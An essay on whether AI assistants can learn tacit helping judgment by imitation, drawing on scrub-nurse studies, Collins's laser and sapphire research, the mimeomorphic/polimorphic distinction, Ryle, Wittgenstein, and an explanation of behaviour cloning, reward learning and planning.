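# Can helpfulness be learned by imitation? Tacit judgment in human and machine assistants

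## What is good help, and which part of it is tacit?

Skilled helpers, such as nurses, secretaries and research assistants, rely on judgment that they can only partly put into words. Sociologists have long studied how people pass such judgment on. Machine learning has made the question practical, because engineers train many AI assistants on records of what capable people did and hope that the assistants learn the judgment as well as the behaviour. The operating theatre is a good place to examine what that judgment consists of, because researchers have filmed the work there and timed it to fractions of a second.

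### The scrub nurse

A scrub nurse hands the surgeon sterile instruments during an operation, and an experienced one often has the next instrument ready before the surgeon asks. For *Recapturing the History of Surgical Practice Through Simulation-based Re-enactment*, a surgeon and a historian reunited retired surgical teams and had them remove a gallbladder as they would have in 1983, from a silicone body with a pig's organs inside. The nurse kept her eyes on the wound. At times she picked up an instrument nobody had requested and held it ready for up to two minutes. When the surgeon's request tailed off ("Sister, give me a..."), she named the instrument, handed it to him, or suggested several that might do.

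The model did not bleed, so these sessions show little about how a nurse copes with surprises. Studies of live operations show more. In *Instrumental action* (2007), Svensson, Heath and Luff analysed how nurses and surgeons pass implements to one another. The nurse lays out the instruments to match the order of the work and rearranges them when a problem comes up, and each person adjusts the handover to what the other is doing at that moment. In *Embodied action, projection, and institutional action* (2021), Heath and Luff found that people who know how a task usually runs can prepare for the next step and even begin it early. They also have ways of softening a move made too early.

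In *Embedding instruction in practice* (2009), Svensson, Luff and Heath describe a surgeon who had exposed a tumour in the sinus above a patient's eyebrows and was explaining it to two trainees. The nurse had put the drill ready for the next part of the operation and was cleaning another instrument. As the surgeon said "and you can just see", the nurse turned to scan the trolley. The surgeon interrupted herself to say "freer please" (a freer is a tool for lifting bone), and the nurse passed it at once, just as the surgeon needed it to show the trainees the region around the tumour. The drill she had prepared for the next step would have been useless for the lesson. The surgeon named the tool, so the nurse did not have to guess it, but her early turn to the trolley suggests that she was following the explanation as well as the operation.

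Such attention saves time. Korkiakangas, Weldon and colleagues (2014), in *Nurse–surgeon object transfer*, observed 20 operations and found that a handover took less than a second when the nurse stood close and followed the surgeon's movements, and more than a second when the nurse stood further back and did not follow them. The comparison does not separate the effect of standing close from that of watching closely, and standing close presumably makes watching easier.

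### Whose goal counts

The principal is the person on whose behalf a helper acts and whose goals define success. Operating room nurses treat the patient as the principal, even though the surgeon makes the requests. In *Expanding the non-technical skills vocabulary of operating room nurses*, Sirevåg, Tjoflåt and Hansen (2023) collected written accounts from 96 experienced Norwegian nurses, who took pride in putting the patient's interest first even where this threatened their own position in the team. One nurse had asked surgeons to stop and change gloves, often against their wishes, and wrote, "I refuse to give them instruments until we have re-established sterility".

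These nurses volunteered for the survey and described their own conduct, so their answers are better evidence of the standard they hold than of how often they meet it. The definition of good help depends on the standard. The patient is the principal, and the surgeon's requests are usually the best guide to what the patient needs. When a request serves the patient, as nearly every request for scissors does, the nurse can treat the surgeon's immediate aim as the patient's. But a nurse who promptly carries out a request that conflicts with the patient's needs is not helping.

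### What the nurse cannot tell

Much of the skill can be written in a manual. *Assisting during microsurgery*, a set of tips for eye surgery, tells the nurse to stand diagonally across from the surgeon, keep her fingers off the part of the handle the surgeon will grip, and present the instrument at the angle of a pen. Some anticipation can also be taught as a simple rule. *The importance of the perioperative nurse* says that during a cataract operation, the nurse prepares for a vitrectomy (removal of the gel that fills the eye) as soon as any of that gel appears, before the surgeon asks.

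The rest is tacit knowledge, which a person uses but has not put, or cannot put, into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the often-quoted remark in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". He had already given the standard example in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). He could say that he knew how to ride a bicycle, but that did not mean he could tell how he kept his balance on it. Polanyi's explanation was that people know some things only by relying on them while they attend to something else. A nurse who is watching the wound may rely on the slowing of the surgeon's hand without attending to the hand, and afterwards she has little to report about it.

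The retired surgical teams support his view. In interviews before the re-enactment, they described the main stages of the operation but said little about how they worked together. When they watched themselves on video, they kept noticing things they had been unaware of doing, such as anticipating a colleague's needs and passing instruments unprompted. Their interviews had left out the behaviour that made the nurse a good helper.

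They could name it once they saw it, though, so some tacit knowledge is merely unsaid. The sociologist Harry Collins has sorted tacit knowledge into kinds according to why it stays unsaid. Bezemer, Cope and colleagues (2016) give an example in *Microanalysis of video from the operating room*, from their recordings of 42 operations in London. Textbooks tell surgeons to create a "safety window" before they clip the duct of the gallbladder. Trainees learn what counts as one in a given hospital, and how much doubt is acceptable, only by taking part. Yet the researchers think that close analysis of video can make such norms explicit. For the scrub nurse, the part that stays tacit is mostly judging which of the many things she can see matters now, and how sure she has to be before she acts without asking.

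### A test of responsiveness

Bezemer and colleagues also log an exchange in which a surgeon says "Scissors please" and the nurse asks whether he means dissecting scissors. He says no, she offers stitch scissors, and he takes them about six and a half seconds after the request began. A surgeon might use the same two words whether he wants to cut tissue or thread.

Help is responsive if it changes in the right way when the principal's goal or situation changes, even if the request reads the same. We can test for responsiveness by changing the goal behind a request without changing its wording, and checking whether the help changes correctly.

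A high success rate can hide complete failure on this test. Suppose nine in ten requests for scissors are for dissecting scissors. A nurse who always passes dissecting scissors is right 90 per cent of the time. But if we pair requests that have the same words and different goals, and count a pair only when she gets both right, she scores zero.

For the test to be fair, the helper must have some way to discover that the goal has changed, such as seeing a stitch the surgeon has just tied or asking a question. If the evidence fits both goals, asking is a correct response, provided that a wrong guess would do more harm than the question. The nurse in the log did well by that standard, though slowly. A nurse who had watched the thread go in might not have needed to ask.

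Help should also stay the same when only the phrasing of a request changes. One of the retired surgeons barked his requests as "X please sister!" and the other tended to say "I'll need an X", but both are requests for the same instrument.

### Three things to copy

A learner could copy the nurse's movements and words. After memorising one gallbladder operation, they would pass the same instruments in the same order at the same intervals, which would work as long as the next operation went the same way. Even experts sometimes repeat an action when it serves no purpose. During the re-enactment, one nurse angrily shooed away a colleague for coming too close to her sterile trolley, and only later remembered that there was no patient to infect.

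A learner could instead copy the results that the nurse achieves, aiming to put a freer in the surgeon's hand within a second of the request. A robot arm might do that with none of the nurse's posture or gestures. This learner is flexible about means but has fixed the end in advance. If the surgeon now wants the drill, handing over a freer is a mistake, however promptly it is done.

Or the learner could copy how the nurse's choices depend on the principal's goal, including what she would have passed if the surgeon had been about to drill instead of teach. Responsiveness consists of this dependence, which is the hardest of the three to observe. A recording shows only one action, taken for one goal. The learner has to infer from other operations what the nurse would have done for another goal, or find out some other way.

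### How a machine learns to help

Engineers have begun to build machines for this job. *Robotic scrub nurse to anticipate surgical instruments* (Wagner, Jourdan and colleagues, 2024) describes one that works from live video of keyhole surgery. The scrub nurse's task can also help explain the main ways a machine might learn to help, whichever a particular robot uses.

The machine usually ends up with a policy, a rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does next. The rule is normally a neural network, a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers. For a robotic scrub nurse, the observations might be the last minute of video and sound. *Handling tools and implements*, a King's College London research project on these exchanges, lists what a human assistant has to anticipate: which tool, when, and in what way. The policy would have to decide all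 of these, and its options would have to include "wait" and "ask".

One way to train a policy is from demonstrations. A demonstration is a recorded example of an expert or helper acting in a situation, and imitation learning is the training of a policy to act as the demonstrations do. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, turns the job into prediction. The machine receives what the nurse could see at some moment and has to predict what she did next. Training then adjusts the numbers so as to make her actual choices as probable as possible:

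$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is an observation, $a_i$ is the action the demonstrator took next, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$ is the probability that the policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to that action. If the recordings contain ten moments that look identical to the machine, and the nurse passed dissecting scissors in seven of them and stitch scissors in three, the best-scoring policy gives the two actions probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. The formula does not include the surgeon's goal. Chatbot developers use the same method, which they call supervised fine-tuning. They start with a language model trained to predict the text in a huge collection, then train it further on example answers.

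A machine can also learn from reward, a number that scores how well it did. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, and training raises the probability of those that earn more reward. This requires no demonstrator, but somebody has to decide what to reward. Bezemer and colleagues describe coding whether the surgeon accepts or rejects each instrument that a nurse offers unasked, and a designer could easily turn those codes into a reward of one or zero. The Norwegian nurse who withheld instruments until the field was sterile would score badly under that reward.

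Planning means choosing an action by working out the likely results of several options. Suppose a planner handing instruments to a surgeon loses six seconds by passing the wrong one, two seconds by asking, and none by passing the right one. If it is 60 per cent sure the surgeon wants dissecting scissors, it expects to lose 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 seconds by passing them, so it asks. At 90 per cent, the expected loss falls to 0.6 seconds, so it passes them. Passing becomes the better choice once the planner is more than two-thirds sure. The planner therefore needs a sensible estimate of what the surgeon wants. Assistance games, a model of help in which only the human knows the goal at the start, are meant to address this problem.

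Designers often combine these methods. They may train a policy on demonstrations and then improve it with reward, or give a planner a model of human behaviour learned from recordings. Here, learning by imitation means the part that relies on records of good helpers.

A learner, human or machine, learns from records of good helpers to act as they did. Under what conditions will its help change correctly when the principal's goal changes but the request stays the same, including for goals that rarely or never appear in the records?

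## How do people acquire a tacit skill?

People who want to learn a difficult skill usually spend time with someone who already has it. In 1971 Harry Collins, then a master's student in sociology, began to study what they learn this way that they could not learn by reading. He chose physicists who were learning to build a new kind of laser. Unlike assistants, they were not acting for someone else, but anyone could tell whether they had acquired the skill, because a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021).

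### Building a laser

The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser runs on carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. The current has to spread evenly through the gas, but at that pressure it tends to jump across in a single arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem with pulses of current too short for an arc to form, and announced the device early in 1970. The laser was not large or very expensive. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, put the cost of the equipment at between £500 and £2,000, and reported that anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

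In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories, two in government and five in university departments, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He traced them by asking at each one who else was working on it. To check that he had missed nobody, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, which turned up three laboratories; looked through applications for research grants, which turned up four; and searched for papers that cited the original articles, which turned up one. All were already on his list. He interviewed people at all seven in depth, usually with a tour of the apparatus, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

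Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved somebody moving to another laboratory for a long period. Physicists often went home after one visit, failed, and came back with more questions.

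A British group outside the seven built what they believed was an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere. It did not work, and they gave up, unable to explain why. Other builders succeeded with very rough copies. One design needed electrodes with a particular curved profile. The laboratory that supplied the design described the curve with a set of equations and gave the impression that it had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found these electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed them roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the unnecessary precision added perhaps six months and £2,000 to the work.

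The builders did not know which features of the laser mattered, and often the people they were copying did not know either. One researcher at the Canadian laboratory noticed that another group's laser owed its success to the electrical properties of a transformer, which everyone at the time thought insignificant. He noticed this only because of his previous experience. Another builder told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how these lasers worked.

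### Copying the lead

Collins's best example of a detail that nobody knew to mention is the length of a wire. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge and releases it into the top electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the electrode, because the diagram shows which parts to connect and not how far apart they should be. But a long lead has a high inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current, and this laser depends on sudden pulses. The finished device looked right but did not work. Someone who had visited a successful laboratory would copy the complicated metal frame used there to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. This kept the lead short, and the laser worked even if the visitor did not know that the length of the lead mattered.

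Collins treats this as a case of tacit knowledge passing from one laboratory to another. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that nobody seems to have known anything about the lead. He argues that the short leads came from copying, not from sensitivity to their length. Collins's general answer to this kind of objection, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, is that knowing something means being able to do it, whether or not one knows how one does it.

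The disagreement is partly about the word "knowledge", but it also bears on responsiveness. Suppose two laboratories both use short leads, but only one knows why. Their lasers work equally well. Then a new experiment calls for a bigger capacitor that does not fit the frame. The physicists who know why the leads are short will build another frame. Those who only copied the design may put the new capacitor on the bench, and their laser will stop working without their knowing why. As with the nurse and the two kinds of scissors, we can tell the two laboratories apart only by changing the situation.

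Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser itself. Two of the people Collins interviewed described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. Two second-hand reports are weak evidence, but they are what one would expect if the particulars left out many important details. Someone who has only the description cannot look at a learner's apparatus and notice that something is in the wrong place.

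### Measuring sapphire

Twenty-five years later Collins followed the transfer of a skill more closely. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted to make the mirrors from a material that rings for a very long time when struck, because it adds less noise to the signal. Physicists measure this property by the quality factor, or Q. For about twenty years a team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire had a Q of up to 400 million at room temperature. Nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian results.

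*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) explains why measuring the Q of sapphire is so hard. The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, makes it ring with an electric field, and times how fast the ringing dies away. Energy can leak into the thread, its clamp, or the remaining air, and any leak makes the Q look lower than it is. A falsely high reading is much harder to get, short of cheating, so most of the skill lies in preventing leaks.

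In the summer of 1998 physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. They did not get a high reading on either visit. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow team tried it with 20 different suspensions over three weeks without getting a reading above about 20 million. When they wrote to tell him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. The Glasgow physicists carried on where a sceptic might have stopped, because a week of working beside him had convinced them that he was careful and honest.

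Checkhov returned in June 1999 with another crystal. The team spent about 90 hours in a week in the laboratory and measured a Q of more than 100 million, the first time anyone had done so in the West. They got a similar result with a piece of American sapphire. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurements at Stanford without any Russian present.

Much of what the Glasgow team had learned was practical. They had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov pumped for half as long, since trial runs did not need the best vacuum, and so fitted in more of them. He hung the crystal on a very short thread, which is less likely to vibrate at the crystal's own frequency and draw energy from it. He used fine silk where they had used steel piano wire, and he kept making tiny adjustments to the clamp. He also greased the thread. The Moscow team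 had written in their book that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important, but the exact amount can't be put into words. Checkhov sometimes used lard and sometimes ran the thread over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method and found that some of them had better skin for it than others, so their notebooks came to include entries such as "Fred-greased Russian thread". With practice, one of them could look at the band of grease on a crystal and judge roughly whether it was enough.

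The leader of the Glasgow team said the main thing they learned was patience. They used to accept a value once several runs in a morning had produced it. Checkhov would go on for days, varying the set-up slightly each time, before he believed such a result. They adopted his standard for when to stop. Collins thinks scientists could publish part of this. They might report, for example, that the first success took 165 runs over 17 months and that an experienced team now needs about seven. A reader who had failed 50 times would then know that this was normal.

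### Why some knowledge stays unsaid

In his later work, Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge: relational, somatic and collective. He admits in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that his earlier writings conflated them.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been. An expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the learner needs to hear. In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, the physician Henry describes a doctor who is running late and examines a rash without noticing that the patient is annoyed at the wait. He would probably help her better if he knew. He could find out by paying attention, or she could tell him.

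Somatic tacit knowledge is unsaid because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Polanyi's bicycle belongs here. A rider who starts to tip over has to steer into a curve on that side, and Polanyi gave a formula for its radius $r$, where $v$ is the speed and $\alpha$ is the angle of the lean:

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}$$

No human can ride a bicycle by working out this formula, though a robot with fast enough reactions might. A doctor's tone of voice is a similar case in helping people. Henry and his colleagues filmed consultations and showed the films to the doctors and patients. A few of the doctors said they adjusted their tone to the subject and to what the patient needed. The patients rarely mentioned tone, although other studies have linked it to patient satisfaction. Henry suggests that the patients could not listen for it while also talking and trying to remember their symptoms.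 Instruments could record the pitch and pace of a reassuring voice, but a young doctor could not talk by following those numbers, just as a cyclist could not ride by following the formula.

Collective tacit knowledge depends on social judgements that vary with the context. One of the patients was satisfied with her doctor because he was much kinder than her last one. To agree or disagree with her, one has to know what counts as kindness in a doctor, and Henry thinks that nobody could write a general rule for it. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short of perfection and still be acceptable. A research assistant needs this sort of knowledge too. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, points out that some published papers look exactly like others in the same journal, yet specialists in the field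 ignore them. An assistant who has not spent time among specialists might find such a paper and pass it on without knowing this.

According to Collins, people can easily put relational knowledge into words, at least a bit at a time. They can also explain somatic knowledge in principle, by studying it scientifically or by building a machine that does the same thing. He says collective knowledge cannot be made explicit "as far as we can foresee". He adds that this is not a prophecy, and his caution is wise, because in 2016 he also wrote that fluent speech was still a distant dream in computing, and language models made that remark outdated within a few years.

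Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, doubts that collective tacit knowledge exists. He argues that Collins has confused a logical claim about what understanding requires with a factual claim about groups, and that people's ordinary ability to understand and interpret one another would explain the same things. The difference may matter little to a learner, who has to pick up a profession's idea of kindness from other people whether it belongs to the group or to each member separately.

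In practice the three kinds of tacit knowledge nearly always occur together, and they feel the same to the person who lacks them. A nurse judging how sure she must be before acting unasked may rely on all three. She may know this surgeon's habits, which somebody could have told her. She reads the movement of his hand faster than she could describe it. And she has a sense of how much initiative the people in this operating theatre will accept from a nurse.

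### Taking part

Sociologists use "socialisation" to mean acquiring a group's language, practices and standards by taking part in its life. Collins thinks all experts acquire their expertise this way, though he allows that someone can learn to talk and judge as the experts do without doing the practical work. An apprentice watches, but she also acts, and other people respond to what she does.

Trainees in robotic surgery watch operations but do little of the work themselves. Surgeons in the United States carried out more than 693,000 robot-assisted operations in 2017, 73 per cent more than five years earlier. For *Shadow Learning*, Beane (2019) spent two years observing robotic and traditional open surgery at five sites, and also interviewed people at 13 leading teaching hospitals. In open surgery, trainees learned well by taking on more and more of the operation. In robotic surgery they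 got "ten to twenty times less practice", Beane told his university, UC Santa Barbara.

In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon can take over the controls entirely, leaving the trainee with nothing to do. One trainee quoted by Medical Xpress (2018) compared it to being "a kid sitting in the corner with a dunce cap". In open surgery, the same trainee said, "you're still working" even after a mistake. All the trainees were legally entitled to perform robotic surgery when they finished their training, but very few had learned it well. Those few bent the rules, and some, for example, concentrated on robotic surgery while still in medical training. Beane calls this "shadow learning", and writes in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Problem Solving* that hospitals tolerate it for its results.

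Beane did not assign trainees to one kind of surgery or the other, and the robot may simply be harder to learn. But difficulty alone would not explain the trainees' complaint that they hardly ever got to use it.

Morgan and colleagues (2015) compared watching with teaching more directly, in an experiment where trained tutors passed on the making of Oldowan tools, the simple sharp-edged stones that early humans made more than two million years ago. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* summarises the five conditions. Learners worked out the method without a tutor, learned from a tutor who did no teaching, or were taught with simple visual signals, with gestures, or with gestures and speech. Each condition had between six and eight pairs of tutor and learner. The skill passed on more efficiently as conditions moved from working alone towards full language, so learners who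 had only an example to follow did worse than those with a teacher. With such small groups, the differences between neighbouring conditions are uncertain, and full language did not beat every other condition by a statistically significant margin.

A teacher's corrections show a learner where the limit of acceptable work is, which she cannot learn from watching good work. Nearly everything a competent expert does is acceptable, so someone who watches him sees hardly any results that only just fail. She finds the limit when she produces something doubtful herself and somebody tells her that it will not do. Surgical trainees probably learn their hospital's idea of a "safety window" in this way. Checkhov repeatedly corrected the Glasgow physicists. He would predict that a change to the apparatus would make the reading worse, and when they made the change, it did.

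Learners also find out how long to persist by taking part. One physicist told Collins that a certain type of laser took so much patience to line up that he would never have believed it could work if he had not already known that it did. Learners who trust their teacher keep going through failures that would make others give up, and in Glasgow that trust lasted through months of poor results.

### Simpler explanations

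One objection is that better instructions might have been enough for the learners. *A little knowledge*, a 2014 editorial in Nature, called the significance of expertise passed on by direct contact "moot", meaning open to debate. It noted that scientists deliberately withhold some of what they know and that journals often give them too little space to describe their methods. Openness and longer articles would solve both problems, and some scientists already publish videos of their techniques.

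Collins's own evidence supports much of this. The British universities were competing. One scientist told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth", and others answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing else. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is never enough to let anyone else repeat the work. Some builders thought that the early articles would have misled anyone who relied on them. In the Physics Today interview, almost fifty years later, Collins remembered the journals as having very good information on how to build the laser. The account he published at the time is likely to be more reliable, and it suggests that reading may have failed because the articles contained so little useful information.

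But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation. The laboratory that asked for precisely machined electrodes seems to have believed that precision was necessary. The people who copied a short lead could not have learned why its length mattered from colleagues who did not know. Not all the sources were secretive, either. The Canadians received visitors from all over the world, and one British government laboratory was willing to help the universities because it was so far ahead of them.

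Still, a detail nobody has noticed is different from one nobody could write down. Once physicists understood the lead, they could have passed it on in a single sentence. Collins now accepts that much of what the laser builders knew was relational. Yet in Fetz and Collins (2018), *Cracking the Crystal in STS*, he still says that the ability to build the laser travelled by "socialization, not information transmission". If much of the knowledge was relational, some of what travelled was information, and the builders happened to get it through visits.

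The right test would have given one group complete instructions and no contact, and Collins came close to finding such a case. An American laboratory set out to build a laser from an article that gave scale drawings, photographs and even the manufacturers' part numbers. Its members began by telephoning the authors, and after the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Even a very full description left out something the builders wanted to know, but an ordinary conversation was enough to supply it.

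The sapphire case is better evidence against secrecy, because the Glasgow team failed at first even though Checkhov worked beside them for days. But one reason they failed was a poor crystal, and by the time they succeeded they had a better crystal as well as more practice. The later success at Stanford, with American sapphire, makes it likely that the Glasgow physicist had brought the skill with him. Collins also mentions that an Australian group reported an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire, so contact with Moscow was not the only way to get the result. The famous grease is weaker evidence than it sounds. In Nature's account, Western physicists struggled for years before they discovered that a Russian was greasing the thread with his own skin. But according to Collins, the Russians had already mentioned fat in their book, and using skin was one of two methods that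 worked equally well.

If speech made it more efficient to teach stone toolmaking, then much of that skill can be put into words, at least by a tutor who can see what the learner is doing wrong. The stone tool evidence therefore does not settle the question in favour of tacit knowledge either.

Collins's two best-known studies offer very little evidence about collective tacit knowledge, the kind he thinks nobody can write down. He says himself that none of it seems to have passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because physicists in both places already shared a scientific culture. They knew what a measurement was and what would count as a good one. A newcomer to a hospital, or anywhere else people help each other, has to learn much more, including when a suggestion becomes rude.

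## Which actions can be reproduced by copying what is seen?

A surgeon may welcome a suggestion from an experienced nurse but find the same words rude from a new one. So a new nurse who memorises the experienced nurse's words has not learned to make suggestions, although she could learn to put on sterile gloves by memorising the experienced nurse's movements. In *The shape of actions* (1998), the sociologist Collins and the philosopher Kusch based a theory of what machines can do on this difference.

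### Salutes and greetings

They called the two kinds of action mimeomorphic and polimorphic. Michael Bolton, who teaches software testing, explains on DevelopSense that "morph" means shape and "mimeo-" refers to copying, as in the mimeograph, an old stencil printer. "Poli-" is a pun on two Greek words, *polys* (many) and *polis* (city), because these actions take many forms and depend on social life.

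A mimeomorphic action is one that people mean to do the same way each time, so someone who copies the behaviour reproduces the action. A military salute is an example. Recruits practise until their salutes look alike, and a visitor who copied the movement exactly would get it right. Swinging a golf club and dialling a given telephone number are also mimeomorphic. Collins (2008), in *The New Orthodoxy*, says that a machine only mimics such actions, because it has no intentions, but this makes no difference to somebody who just wants the number dialled.

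A polimorphic action needs different behaviour in different social contexts. Greeting is polimorphic, because a person who greeted everyone the same way every time would soon seem to be joking or making fun of them. Collins imagines meeting his beloved after a long absence and saying "you bastard". She would probably understand that he had missed her, but almost anyone else would take it as an insult, so copying his words would not teach someone how to greet people.

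The same behaviour can also amount to different actions. A person who signs her name may be paying a bill, finishing a love letter or surrendering her country. The surgeon's "Scissors please" is another example.

Many activities combine mimeomorphic and polimorphic actions. Collins counts balancing on a bicycle as mimeomorphic and riding it in traffic as polimorphic, because riders in China and America have to know different conventions. Bolton similarly points out that most North American drivers let the car change gears, but merging into traffic depends on what other drivers expect.

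### Sorting an assistant's work

An assistant's job can be divided in the same way, although the line usually runs through the middle of a task.

| Task | The part to do the same way each time | The part that depends on the people and the occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a form | Copying a date or account number into its box | Deciding what to write under "reason for request" |
| Declining an invitation | Addressing and dating the letter | Choosing how warm to be and whether to give the real reason |
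| Taking a telephone call | Writing down the caller's number | Deciding whether to interrupt a meeting |
| Passing an instrument | Turning the handle towards the surgeon's hand | Offering an instrument before the surgeon asks |

Suppose an assistant keeps a copy of a tactful letter in which her employer declined to give a lecture. If she sends the same letter to another stranger, it will probably work, but if she uses it to decline a wedding invitation from her employer's oldest friend, the friend will be hurt. Interrupting is even harder to copy, because the only visible part is a knock on the door. The skill lies in deciding when to knock, and most of the time a good assistant decides not to interrupt.

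Whether an action is mimeomorphic also depends on what people will accept. A company that sends every unsuccessful applicant the same letter has made refusing a mimeomorphic action, and most applicants put up with it. Collins and Kusch argue that automation is possible only where a mimeomorphic action can bring about what people want. By that standard, a machine that sends a fixed letter can take over refusals to strangers, but not to friends unless they come to tolerate such letters too.

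### Habit and skill

Almost fifty years earlier, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had distinguished habit from intelligent practice in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In his account, each performance of a habit is a replica of the ones before it, whereas in intelligent practice each performance is "modified by its predecessors". A recruit learns rifle drill by repeating the same motions until he can do them without thinking, but to read a map he needs training, in which criticism and example develop his own judgement. Ryle's mountaineer, crossing icy rocks in the dark in a high wind, tests his footing, drops what fails and keeps what works, so he is still learning how to walk there as he crosses.

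An observer cannot tell from a single performance which of the two it is. A clown who trips on purpose can look just like a clumsy man. Ryle asks whether a soldier who hits the bull's eye could do it again if the wind strengthened, the range changed or the target moved. A skilled soldier could, or at least his next few shots would get closer and closer to the centre. On this view, skill is a disposition, a fact about what someone would do under various conditions, so a camera cannot record it separately from the performance. The test of responsiveness also depends on what someone would do under different conditions.

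Ryle also associated habit with acting automatically. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, argues that Ryle ran together two senses of the phrase. Sometimes it explains how a person can succeed without paying attention, as when an experienced nurse passes the right instrument while hardly thinking about it. Sometimes it explains why a performance misfires, as when the nurse in the re-enacted operation shooed a colleague away from her trolley without thinking, although there was no patient to protect. A helper can therefore act automatically and still be responsive.

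Ryle's distinction differs from Collins and Kusch's. His marksman exercises intelligence in adjusting to wind and distance, but instruments can measure both, so marksmanship looks much more like balancing on a bicycle than like greeting a friend. An action is polimorphic if the way the behaviour has to vary depends on social matters, such as whether an old friend will read a short letter as a snub. Variation alone is not enough.

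Ryle thought people could learn even rules without hearing them stated. A boy could learn chess by watching other people's moves and noticing which of his own they accepted. If so, he can learn something general from examples and other people's reactions and apply it to positions he has never seen.

### Going on in the same way

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) poses a puzzle about how this is possible. A teacher shows a pupil how to write a series by adding two each time. The pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil is baffled, because he thinks he has gone on in the same way. He understood the instruction as we would understand "add two up to 1,000, then four up to 2,000", and everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both rules.

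More examples would not remove the difficulty, because any finite list fits more than one rule. The numbers 2, 4, 6 fit the formula $2n$, for $n = 1, 2, 3$. They also fit

$$2n + (n-1)(n-2)(n-3)$$

because the added part is zero for each of the first three numbers. The fourth number is 8 under the first formula and 14 under the second. If the teacher supplies 8 as well, someone can write a longer formula that agrees with all four numbers and departs from $2n$ at the fifth.

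Even a pupil who is told the rule has to know how to apply it. Collins calls this the "rules regress". His example is the rule that a guest should bring a bottle of wine to a dinner party but buy one at a restaurant. To follow it, she needs a way to tell which occasion she is at, and if that is another rule, she needs to know how to apply that one too. She would be unsure what to do if a friend who owns a restaurant cooked dinner there on its night off.

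People can learn from examples. Nearly every child who learns to add two goes on correctly past 1,000. But the puzzle shows that the examples alone do not produce this result. The child must already find some ways of continuing more natural than others, and roughly the same ones that other people do. Wittgenstein emphasised training and shared reactions. A machine also needs a tendency to continue one way rather than another, which comes from its design and earlier learning. Its answers may then match people's on every example but differ on later cases.

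### Copying a performance and copying a policy

In a 2010 passage quoted by DevelopSense, Collins wrote that copying visible behaviour is unlikely to reproduce a polimorphic action, because the right behaviour changes with the context. This is correct about a learner who copies a single piece of behaviour, like the assistant with her one tactful letter. But behaviour cloning uses each action together with what the demonstrator observed, and is meant to copy how behaviour depends on context. If a good assistant writes differently to friends and strangers, her letters are evidence of how she varies them, as long as the learner can also see who received each one.

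Even riding a bicycle requires a mapping, from the bicycle's lean to how the rider steers. A machine that only replayed a recording of a good cyclist's steering would fall over at the first bump the cyclist had not met, and Collins himself supposes that bicycle-riding machines use feedback. Doing a mimeomorphic action "the same way each time" must therefore allow for different movements in different physical conditions. The mapping for balance depends on a few quantities, such as speed and angle, while the mapping for a greeting depends on who the people are, how they last parted and what would offend them.

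Copying is difficult because there are so many contexts. Suppose an assistant decides whether to interrupt her employer by considering three kinds of caller (relatives, clients and salespeople), whether the employer is alone, in a meeting or on the telephone, and whether the matter is urgent. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 contexts. If the records of her decisions cover 12 of them, six remain. She can either interrupt or take a message in each, so 2⁶ = 64 policies agree with every record. Ten more yes-or-no details would raise the number of contexts to 18,432. No set of records will cover them all, so the learner has to assume that some contexts are alike. It might assume that urgency matters equally whoever is calling. This would fill many of the gaps, but it would give the wrong answer for salespeople if the employer never wants to hear from them, however urgent they say the matter is.

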